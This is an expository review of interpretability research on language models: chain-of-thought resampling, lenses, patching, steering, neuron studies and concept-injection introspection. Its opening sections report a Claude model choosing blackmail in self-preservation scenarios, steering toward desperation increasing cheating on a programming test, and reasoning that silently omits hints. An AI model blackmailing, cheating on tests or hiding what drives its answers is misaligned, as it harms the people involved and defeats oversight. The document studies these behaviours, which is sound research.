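The cause may also be inside the network and never appear in the text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose blackmail 22% of the time in scenarios like this one. Strengthening a pattern of activations associated with desperation raised that rate, and strengthening one associated with calm lowered it. Strengthening the desperation pattern also increased cheating in a programming test, sometimes with reasoning that read as composed and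 methodical. Resampling that reasoning sentence by sentence might not have found the cause. The experiment doesn't contradict the result about self-preservation sentences, because it used a different model and a pattern associated with desperation isn't the same as a goal of surviving.

Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding, not definitive evidence. It is good evidence about one kind of sentence in one scenario, but much weaker evidence about whether these models have anything like a drive to preserve themselves.

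### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

Earlier studies often tested a chain of thought by writing a new sentence into it. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write the sentence at that point, and on-policy if it plausibly would. To make an on-policy edit, they sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or concern about ethics.

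They compared this with off-policy sentences, which they wrote by hand, took from another model, or took from the same model's reasoning elsewhere. All the sentences were meant to discourage blackmail or, in a second scenario, leaking Kyle's secret. The off-policy sentences hardly changed how often the models did either, while some on-policy sentences reduced the rate by up to 100%.

The table shows what happened immediately after the insertion, including in a third test on mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model responded to the sentence but kept to its plan.

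| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Leaking: ignored | Leaking: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, elsewhere | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
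| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

On-policy and handwritten sentences differ less in their immediate effects than in their effects on final behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the plan only about three percentage points more often than handwritten ones. In mathematics, the models ignored on-policy sentences more than three times as often as handwritten ones. On-policy sentences may therefore have an advantage only in certain kinds of task.

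A sentence's effect also can't depend on who wrote it, since the network gives the same probabilities for the same text. The handwritten sentences differed from the model's own in their wording. They were general, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one of the model's own, "However, that's speculative", responded to a far-fetched idea in the sentence before. Generating candidates from the model is a convenient way to find sentences that fit, and may avoid the confusion that an out-of-place sentence causes.

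That confusion can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that disrupting the format of a model's reasoning alone changed its decisions, so counting every changed decision made the model seem to depend on the content of its reasoning much more than it did. When the researchers instead compared partial reasoning with neutral filler, the dependence was modest but statistically reliable.

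### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Resampling can show how the missing information affected the text, though it can't recover that information from the text alone. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They asked each question 100 times each way and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the professor.

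They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first sentence of the chain, and generated 100 continuations. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Without the hint in the prompt, only the kept sentences could carry its influence. Activation patching is the counterpart inside the network, where researchers copy activations from one run into another.

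As Macar and colleagues kept more sentences of the model's reasoning, the suggested answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint slightly changes many choices along the way, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. If they are right, someone looking for a lie in such a chain of reasoning won't find one, because each sentence is only slightly biased.

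Some of the increase was inevitable because all 40 chains ended in the suggested answer, so keeping more of any chain would make that answer more common. A useful control would be chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The gradual shape of the curves is better evidence of nudging, but the model could also have chosen the professor's answer immediately and then written an increasingly one-sided case for it. That text would also make a model without the hint gradually more likely to give that answer. The stronger argument for nudging is that hints of this kind fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be strange if the model simply adopted the suggested answer and then justified it.

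Training also affects whether a model mentions a hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% just by following them. Each of four changes to the training method made the models mention the hints much more often.

### Many chains at once

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study bias in hiring. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level computing job. They changed only the names on the résumés, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions. The researchers generated 500 chains of thought for each version of eight résumés. They regenerated each chain from every sentence only once, relying on the number of chains to average out the noise, and then grouped similar sentences.

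When a model was reasoning about one résumé, writing that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. Several times, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Resampling can reveal this lack of effect, whereas counting which sentences go with which decisions cannot.

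Sentences that made an interview more likely tended to appear more often with the names that the decisions favored, but the correlation was weak, at 0.25. In a separate statistical model, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men. That model used ordinary correlations, not resampling, and its result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The meaning of individual sentences is also uncertain. According to the paper, calling a candidate overqualified discouraged an interview, yet its tables list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the sentences that most encouraged one on four résumés.

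### Does the text carry the computation?

Resampling can only identify a reason that influences the outcome through the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds by training probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations. On fairly easy exam questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before another model could from the text. On difficult science questions, both the probes and the other model started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

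For an easy question, resampling would probably give the same answer from every point in the reasoning. That would correctly show that the written reasoning made no difference, but not how the model arrived at the answer. Resampling is more likely to find the steps that matter on hard questions, where the model needs its written steps. Bogdan and colleagues partly avoided the problem by choosing questions the model sometimes got wrong, and by ignoring everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed.

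Resampling also takes a lot of computation. If continuations are on average half as long as the original, analysing a chain of about 4,200 tokens takes around 30 million tokens. Doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the computation, because there are twice as many places to cut and the continuations are twice as long. *Forking Fast* reduces the computation to about a quarter by pooling results from neighbouring positions between forks. This doesn't make the forks harder to find, although the raw data were slightly more accurate for the largest ones. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes measuring how earlier parts of a chain affect a particular later part that the model has already written. This avoids generating new continuations, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if its reasoning had taken another course.

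## What can be learned by opening up a model?

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the activations that produce its text, as crystal_revenge urged. Different methods support different claims. Reading methods show that some piece of information is present in the activations. Interventions change the activations to test whether the model uses that information. Researchers use circuit tracing to propose a whole chain of steps from the prompt to the output, which they then have to confirm with interventions.

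### Reading activations

The simplest way to read information from a model's activations is with a linear probe. To test whether a layer's activations distinguish French from English, a researcher runs the network on many texts, saves the layer's activation vector h for each one, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for French and negative for English. If the probe also classifies new texts correctly, the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two languages.

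Testing a probe on new texts is essential. Llama's vectors have 16,384 numbers, and a probe with that many inputs can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 16,385 typical vectors, even a random one. A probe that passes this test may still have found something the model never uses. Even an untrained network has different vectors for French and English text, because the tokens are different.

The logit lens needs no labels and no fitting. *interpreting GPT*, a blog post from 2020, introduced it. Normally the network turns only the last layer's vector into probabilities, but the lens does the same with the vector h from any layer ℓ:

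lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(h_ℓ)).

W is the output table, with one vector per token, and norm rescales h to a standard size. The result shows which token the network would score highest if it stopped at that layer.

The post applied the lens to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, as it read a passage about GPT-3. The first layers often gave nonsense. Later ones gave sensible guesses, such as "enormous" after "GPT-3, an". The guesses usually came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "an aut", the guess was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive".

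The lens works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the middle layers tend to use the same directions as the last one. But the post points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still do exactly the same computation, in which case the lens would produce gibberish. Something similar seems to happen in the smaller versions of GPT-Neo, a family of open models modelled on GPT-3. In these, the lens shows extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. Gibberish from the lens is therefore not evidence that the information is missing.

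Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tries to correct for such changes between layers. Its Jacobian lens first works out how a small change to the vector at position t in layer ℓ would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones (t′ ≥ t). It averages this over a thousand texts to get a matrix J for each layer, and applies the matrix before the usual output step:

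J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens picks out words that the vector tends to make the model write at some point, not only the next word. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but as it did so the lens showed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". The method can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Others have since proposed many variants, and mischief (2026) drew a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*.

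### Changing activations

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe or lens has found, researchers have to change the model's internals. Ablation removes a component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value. Removing anything does some damage, so the result means little unless researchers compare it with the effect of removing something else of the same size.

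Activation patching needs two runs of the network. Suppose that run A has the prompt "The capital of France is" and run B has "The capital of Germany is". The researcher repeats run A but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the one from run B:

h_ℓ,t (A) ← h_ℓ,t (B).

Let m be the logit of "Berlin" minus the logit of "Paris". The effect of the patch is

effect = (m_patched − m_A) / (m_B − m_A).

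If m is −4 in run A, +4 in run B and +2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 75%. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the difference between the two countries matters. Copying the last layer's vector at the last position always gives 100%, because that vector alone determines all the logits. The informative results are how early a patch works and how little of the vector needs to be copied.

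The Jacobian lens gives every word a direction in the residual stream. This allows a very small patch, in which the researchers swap the amounts of two words in a vector and leave the rest unchanged. When they suppressed all the strongly active word directions, Claude could still write fluently and understand its input, but had trouble with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out. This result is better evidence that the model uses these directions than lens readings alone.

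Steering adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream, h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. The experiment that made Claude more likely to choose blackmail used steering to strengthen a pattern associated with desperation. Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that it normally does, because a large α may create activations that no ordinary text would.

### The seahorse emoji

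There is no seahorse emoji in Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, and a proposal to add one failed in 2018. Many chatbots nevertheless say that it exists, and some then print one wrong emoji after another, correcting themselves each time. The models may have learned the mistake from the many people who also remember such an emoji, or inferred it from the other sea animals in Unicode. Neither explanation accounts for the run of wrong emoji.

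In October 2025, Theia Vogel used the logit lens to examine Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers. The early layers gave unrelated tokens. In the middle layers, the readings at neighbouring positions were "sea" and "horse", and in later layers these words appeared together with the first bytes of an emoji. The readings did not settle on an emoji that exists until the end.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a possible explanation for why a model asked for a seahorse emoji prints a different one. To print a token, the model must build a final vector similar to that token's vector in the output table. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token has that vector, so the sampling code usually picks the token whose vector is nearest.

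A toy example with three numbers per vector, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", shows how this works. Let the final vector be (2, 1, 3):

| Token | Token vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| The word "sea" | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 |

The seahorse emoji would get the highest probability if it were in the output table. Without it, the fish emoji gets 71% and the horse 26%. The earlier layers can't detect the problem in the same forward pass because they run before the output step. Once the fish is in the text, the next pass can process it as input, and the model may then try again.

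Real models often need several tokens for one emoji. In the standard encoding, a tropical fish is the bytes F0 9F 90 A0 and a horse's face is F0 9F 90 B4. A model that writes these bytes as separate tokens first narrows its output to an emoji, then to a group of 64 animal symbols, and finally to a particular animal.

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The arithmetic of the output step follows from the architecture. The readings show that "sea", "horse" and the beginning of an emoji were present in Llama's activations. It is plausible that this combination causes the wrong emoji, but Vogel's evidence comes only from reading the activations, not from changing them. One test would be to replace the seahorse part of the vector with the corresponding part for a dolphin, which has an emoji, and see whether the model outputs the dolphin emoji. Another would be to add an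 invented token to the output table, with a vector built from "seahorse" and "emoji". If the account is right, the model should output the new token and stop there.

### How Claude decides where to break a line

Before researchers can trace a chain of steps, they need units to trace. Anthropic (2025) describes a method that first breaks the activations into features, which are building blocks that people can interpret, and then maps the circuits through which the features affect one another. A common tool for the first stage is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum

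h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training penalizes large values of f as well as errors, so nearly every f is zero for any given token. People infer what a feature means from the texts in which it is active, because the autoencoder doesn't label it.

Gurnee and colleagues used a related tool, with 10 million features, in the study that found a running character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their main example, the text is wrapped at 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding the next word, "aluminum", with its space and full stop would bring the line to 52, so the model should start a new one. Their graph of the features shows the model estimating the length of the current line and the width of the earlier ones, comparing the two to get the space left, and then comparing that space with the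 length of the word it is about to write.

The model's average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve in six dimensions. A probe alone would have wrongly suggested that the model stores the count as one steadily growing number, because a probe with a single direction predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985) after the second of the early layers. On a straight line, the vectors would have to become very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable. A curve avoids this and also lets an attention head compare two counts by rotating one curve onto the other.

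Certain attention heads compare the current character count with the line's width. The query carries the count, and the key at the previous line break carries the width. The weights rotate the two so that they match best when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the line is nearly full. One such head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so it can't measure the remaining space on its own. After finding this head, the researchers predicted that others had to make up for this, and found several with different offsets.

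Two interventions tested the count. When the researchers removed the dimensions that hold it, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. They removed random dimensions as a comparison. The other intervention, swapping in a different count at the end of the 42-character line, used the formula

a_patched = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where a is the activation and μ_c is its average over all tokens at count c. Changing it within the six dimensions was enough to control the prediction. Using real averages makes an unnatural activation less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

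In the most unusual test, the researchers used what they had learned about the heads to predict a new mistake. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. This makes sense in listings of code changes, where "@@" marks a place to start counting from. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text, where it means nothing, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that did serious damage mostly looked like programming symbols, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention generally did more damage. Anyone can check this prediction without access to the weights, but probably no one would have thought of it without studying the heads.

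Gurnee and colleagues first tried to solve the problem with probes and patching alone, and struggled. Probes can detect only what researchers think to look for, and they hadn't thought to separate the count from the line width, didn't expect the width to be stored only at line breaks, and used probes with one direction. The features were also confusing, because dozens of them seemed related to line breaks. The researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on artificial texts of known width. They still don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles uncertainty about the next word.

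### Reading weights without running the network

Some researchers skip the activations and look for meaning in the weights themselves. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies a standard decomposition to the output table:

W = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of V are directions for the final vector, the numbers in S measure how strongly each direction affects the logits, and the columns of U show which tokens it makes more likely. Five lines of code list the top tokens in each column. In GPT-OSS-120B, the top tokens in one column were words used in software, such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". In Gemma-2-2B, the most coherent column contained English words with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most coherent column contained Korean characters.

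These clusters are too orderly to be chance, but the paper boldly infers from them that old books had a dominant influence on Gemma's output table. The old spellings may instead cluster because they were rare in training. Tokens that hardly ever occur get similar corrections, which push their vectors in similar directions. The paper itself uses the decomposition to find a well-known "glitch token", a token that makes models behave strangely, and such tokens are usually rare in training. The two ends of each column are interchangeable, because reversing the signs in both U and V leaves W the same, so code that prints only the top of a column shows an arbitrary half of the result.

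Miyashita also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma's table was virtually unchanged, while some of Qwen's clusters had changed from brackets and punctuation to words in several languages. Qwen had clusters of offensive vocabulary both before and after post-training, so those tokens remain in the vocabulary with related vectors. We can't infer from this how readily the model writes them, because that depends on the final vectors it produces.

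In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. They reported that it could often answer, repair faulty networks and write new ones without training. In November, two papers examined these abilities using Claude Opus 5.5.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the main experiments with several attempts at most tasks and grading rules written in advance. Claude recognized all ten untrained networks as untrained and named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. In all 15 runs on small language models, it found the attention head that copies earlier text, but each time it said the models were trained on English, although one was trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. It said "handwritten digits" in 11 of 21 runs on networks that draw simple shapes.

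Claude was better at repairs. When it edited the weights of a controller for a simulated car, the controller went from never succeeding to always succeeding. Kundu notes that all the repaired and newly written controllers of this kind follow known textbook solutions. Claude could therefore have recognized which solution the network needed and written it in without understanding what the old weights did.

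The results on a real language model are even harder to interpret. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra traced this to one direction written by two of the middle layers and removed it, raising the score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude, with the same limit of 50 batches of practice problems, left those layers alone and changed only the output end. It rescaled the final vector and adjusted the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1%. Rescaling the final vector has the same effect as changing the temperature, and by itself raised the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. Since two quite different edits fixed the same fault, a successful repair doesn't show that the repairer found the cause.

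Ahmed (2026) was more sceptical in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Claude was given the weights of small image classifiers, with no tools and no names for the outputs. It identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, with at least 90% confidence. It also found a real pattern in the last layer that separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes.

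Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were in different places. Claude still found the two groups, but it named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so every class pair it interpreted was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the values within each layer, reducing the network's performance to chance, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence. It also mistook an almost perfect classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs. Ahmed concludes that Claude does accurate arithmetic on parts of the network and fills in the rest from its knowledge of famous datasets.

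This is consistent with Kundu's result on ten untrained networks. An untrained network has the characteristic spread of random starting values, so Claude could recognize it from the values alone. Ahmed's scrambled network kept all its trained values but in the wrong places, so to recognize it Claude would have had to notice that the connections no longer made sense.

Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and Ahmed says they don't refute the original study. The two studies used different models and different types of network, and in the original game experiment the prompt labelled the inputs. Still, both found that a correct answer about training data can come from guessing what such a network is usually used for.

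### Apparent structure in random networks

The main objection to research on model internals is that its tools might produce convincing structure from nothing. Researchers can also mislead themselves, because anyone who examines enough features, neurons or attention heads will find some that seem meaningful.

Heap and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored each feature automatically by having a language model describe it from examples, then checking how well the description predicted where else the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

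A random network has learned nothing, but its vectors still depend on which tokens went in. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active whenever the token is "Monday", and the description of that feature will be accurate. A high score for the description's accuracy can't show that the network computed anything. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomized networks and measuring how abstract a feature is.

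This objection applies much less to the line-break result. A random network might well contain a readable trace of the line length, but it can't predict line breaks, so an ablation would have no such ability to destroy.

The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in an outside replication on two small GPT-2 models. The test was how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would finally predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. It was also better at anticipating the next few tokens, which ought to be the Jacobian lens's strength. Fitting the Jacobian lens's matrix on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

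Skipping the first 32 positions of each text during fitting improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank for the right token in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though this was still far behind the logit lens. The first positions include the attention sink, whose activations are often extreme. The improvement is consistent with a report by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, that some positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

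The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and the larger of the two models has only 355 million parameters, so the replication doesn't show that the Jacobian lens fails on Claude. Interventions support the Jacobian lens on Claude, and *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on another open model. But the replication is a good reason to test the Jacobian lens on a new model before trusting it there.

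The replication also produced a false success. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. But it had only nine different top tokens across all 60 test prompts, mostly commas, spaces and similar filler. These are so common in text that predicting them gets a fair score without reading anything from the activations.

Most of these mistakes would have been easy to catch with a suitable comparison:

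| Method | How it can mislead | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | It finds information that the model doesn't use | The same probe on an untrained network, then an intervention |
| Lens | It favours common tokens whatever the text is | How much the readings differ between unrelated prompts |
| Feature descriptions | They describe the text and not the computation | Features from a network with random weights |
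| Ablation | It damages the model in general | Removing equally active parts that should be irrelevant |
| A language model reading weights | It guesses from familiar datasets | Renumbered outputs and scrambled weights |

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) shows why the comparison matters in ablation. Nordfors silenced about 4% of the neurons in Qwen3.8-27B, a set said to carry the idea of a tipping point. The model could then no longer name that pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem, but it still recognized the subject as ecology. Nordfors also ran good controls, silencing random neurons or the set for another pattern, and neither had this effect. But with the tipping-point set silenced, the model also called the text "Ecological Nonsense" full of invented terms, so the damage went beyond one idea. Nordfors doesn't disclose how the sets were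 chosen, so it is hard to judge what they represent.

### Can single neurons be understood?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought trying to interpret individual neurons was hopeless. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the wide middle part of a feed-forward network, and Llama has 53,248 neurons per layer. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Early studies found neurons that responded to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

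In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. It argues that many apparent mixtures result from growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These would look unrelated to someone who examined only the finished model.

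A 2023 study found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the difference between that and the figure in Cammarata's essay probably comes from better tools and newer models, but some comes from how "interpretable" is defined. Cammarata acknowledges that the essay's figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

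*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with interventions on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations at every step raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because random text rarely mentions a particular topic, such as Colorado, so even a crude description would be enough. In a harder test, the researchers switched off neurons and used the descriptions to simulate them. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair, but only for strong activations.

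inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have many more neurons, and the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needed only 10%, that would still be about 670,000 neurons for a single token. Each of them could have a clear meaning, and an explanation that listed them all would be useless.

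Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Whether such a neuron counts as having one role or two depends on whether one looks at what it adds or what activates it, which may explain part of the disagreement with earlier work. Shone and Dunlap read the added vectors with the Jacobian lens, so their 1% figure doesn't account for concepts the lens can't detect, including those that don't fit into a single token.

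They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although these neurons generally have something to do with the fact. Having neurons that are easy to interpret therefore doesn't make it easy to find or remove a piece of knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with the neurons' vectors worked about as well as steering it with directions found by training. Neurons also helped them show that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

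## Do findings on open models hold for the largest closed ones?

Many of the most informative experiments on model internals used Claude, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat them because Claude's weights are secret. That supports libraryofbabel's view that only the major laboratories can examine the models that matter. crystal_revenge thought small open models were enough to start on. Who is right depends partly on the question. One small model is enough to show that a transformer can learn to count characters, but to predict what Claude will do, researchers need either Claude or a reason to think that another model resembles it in the relevant way.

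Introspection is a good test case because researchers have tried similar experiments on Claude and on more than a dozen open models. The architecture allows a model to draw on its earlier activations when it describes itself, and the experiments test whether trained models do this.

### Injecting a concept into Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by planting a concept in Claude's activations and asking whether it noticed. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer just before Claude answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words:

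v_bread = h(bread) − average of h(other words).

The prompt told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials. It then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, the program added the vector to the residual stream while Claude read the question and wrote its answer.

This is ordinary steering, so it also makes Claude more likely to write "bread". That alone could produce the right answer if Claude were asked what it was thinking about, but it doesn't obviously make Claude more likely to report an injection. Lindsey therefore counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning that concept.

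Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, with the best injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. There were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The models usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones made their text incoherent. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

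The same vectors didn't make Claude answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then they worked in only 9 of 100 trials. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's own reply and then asked about it. Claude called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if the "bread" vector had been present in its activations beforehand. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and says its mechanism could be shallow and narrow.

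### Two results from the same Llama model

An independent researcher repeated the injection experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, and none of 400 trials met all of Lindsey's criteria. At low strengths the concept didn't show up in the answer, and at high strengths it appeared only in gibberish, such as the word "caps" repeated dozens of times. The researcher tentatively concluded that introspection of this kind comes from something specific to Anthropic's post-training.

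Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts and got a different result. When they injected a concept at layer 30, the model reported an injection in 31.7% of its usable responses and named the right concept in 12.9%. At layer 70, it reported an injection in only 4.3%.

The unsuccessful attempt had injected at layer 84 of 126, because that is about two thirds of the way through, and then at layers 70, 90 and 100. It did not include the early layers, where Llama does best. It also used only two concepts, "love" and text in capitals, so its 400 trials are much weaker evidence than 400 trials with different concepts would be. The choice of layer is probably the main reason for the null result. If so, Llama does have the ability, but what was known about where to inject in Claude did not apply to Llama.

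The scoring also differed. Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent responses and accepted loosely related names, such as "cold" for "snow". Their 12.9% is therefore not comparable with Claude's 20% and would be lower under stricter scoring.

### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models they tested can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

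To test detection separately from naming the concept, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. Both results suggest that Qwen often names the concept correctly only because continued steering makes the word more likely.

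Even the reports of noticing are partly suspect. In one of the better settings, an injection led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it could feel hands, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the reports. With injections at many other layers, however, Qwen was about as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, though it had no way of knowing about the other model.

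Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also object that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could do well just by noticing that something was unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections too. That may be a reasonable answer if the only alternative is "nothing happened", so the researchers also offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an option. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly chose "nothing happened".

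Llama 3.1 70B would seem better at introspection than Claude by Lindsey's kind of test, which Singh and colleagues take as a reason to doubt the test. They couldn't test whether Claude would make the same mistake, because outsiders have no access to the model Lindsey used. libraryofbabel's warning applies here. Researchers found a possible flaw in the experiment by studying open models, but only Anthropic can check whether it affects the result for Claude.

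Open models differ in how often they can name an injected concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts. Gemma 3 27B named about 31%, and did so more often when asked about injected thoughts than under steering alone. Since the Qwen result doesn't hold for Gemma, it might not hold for Claude either.

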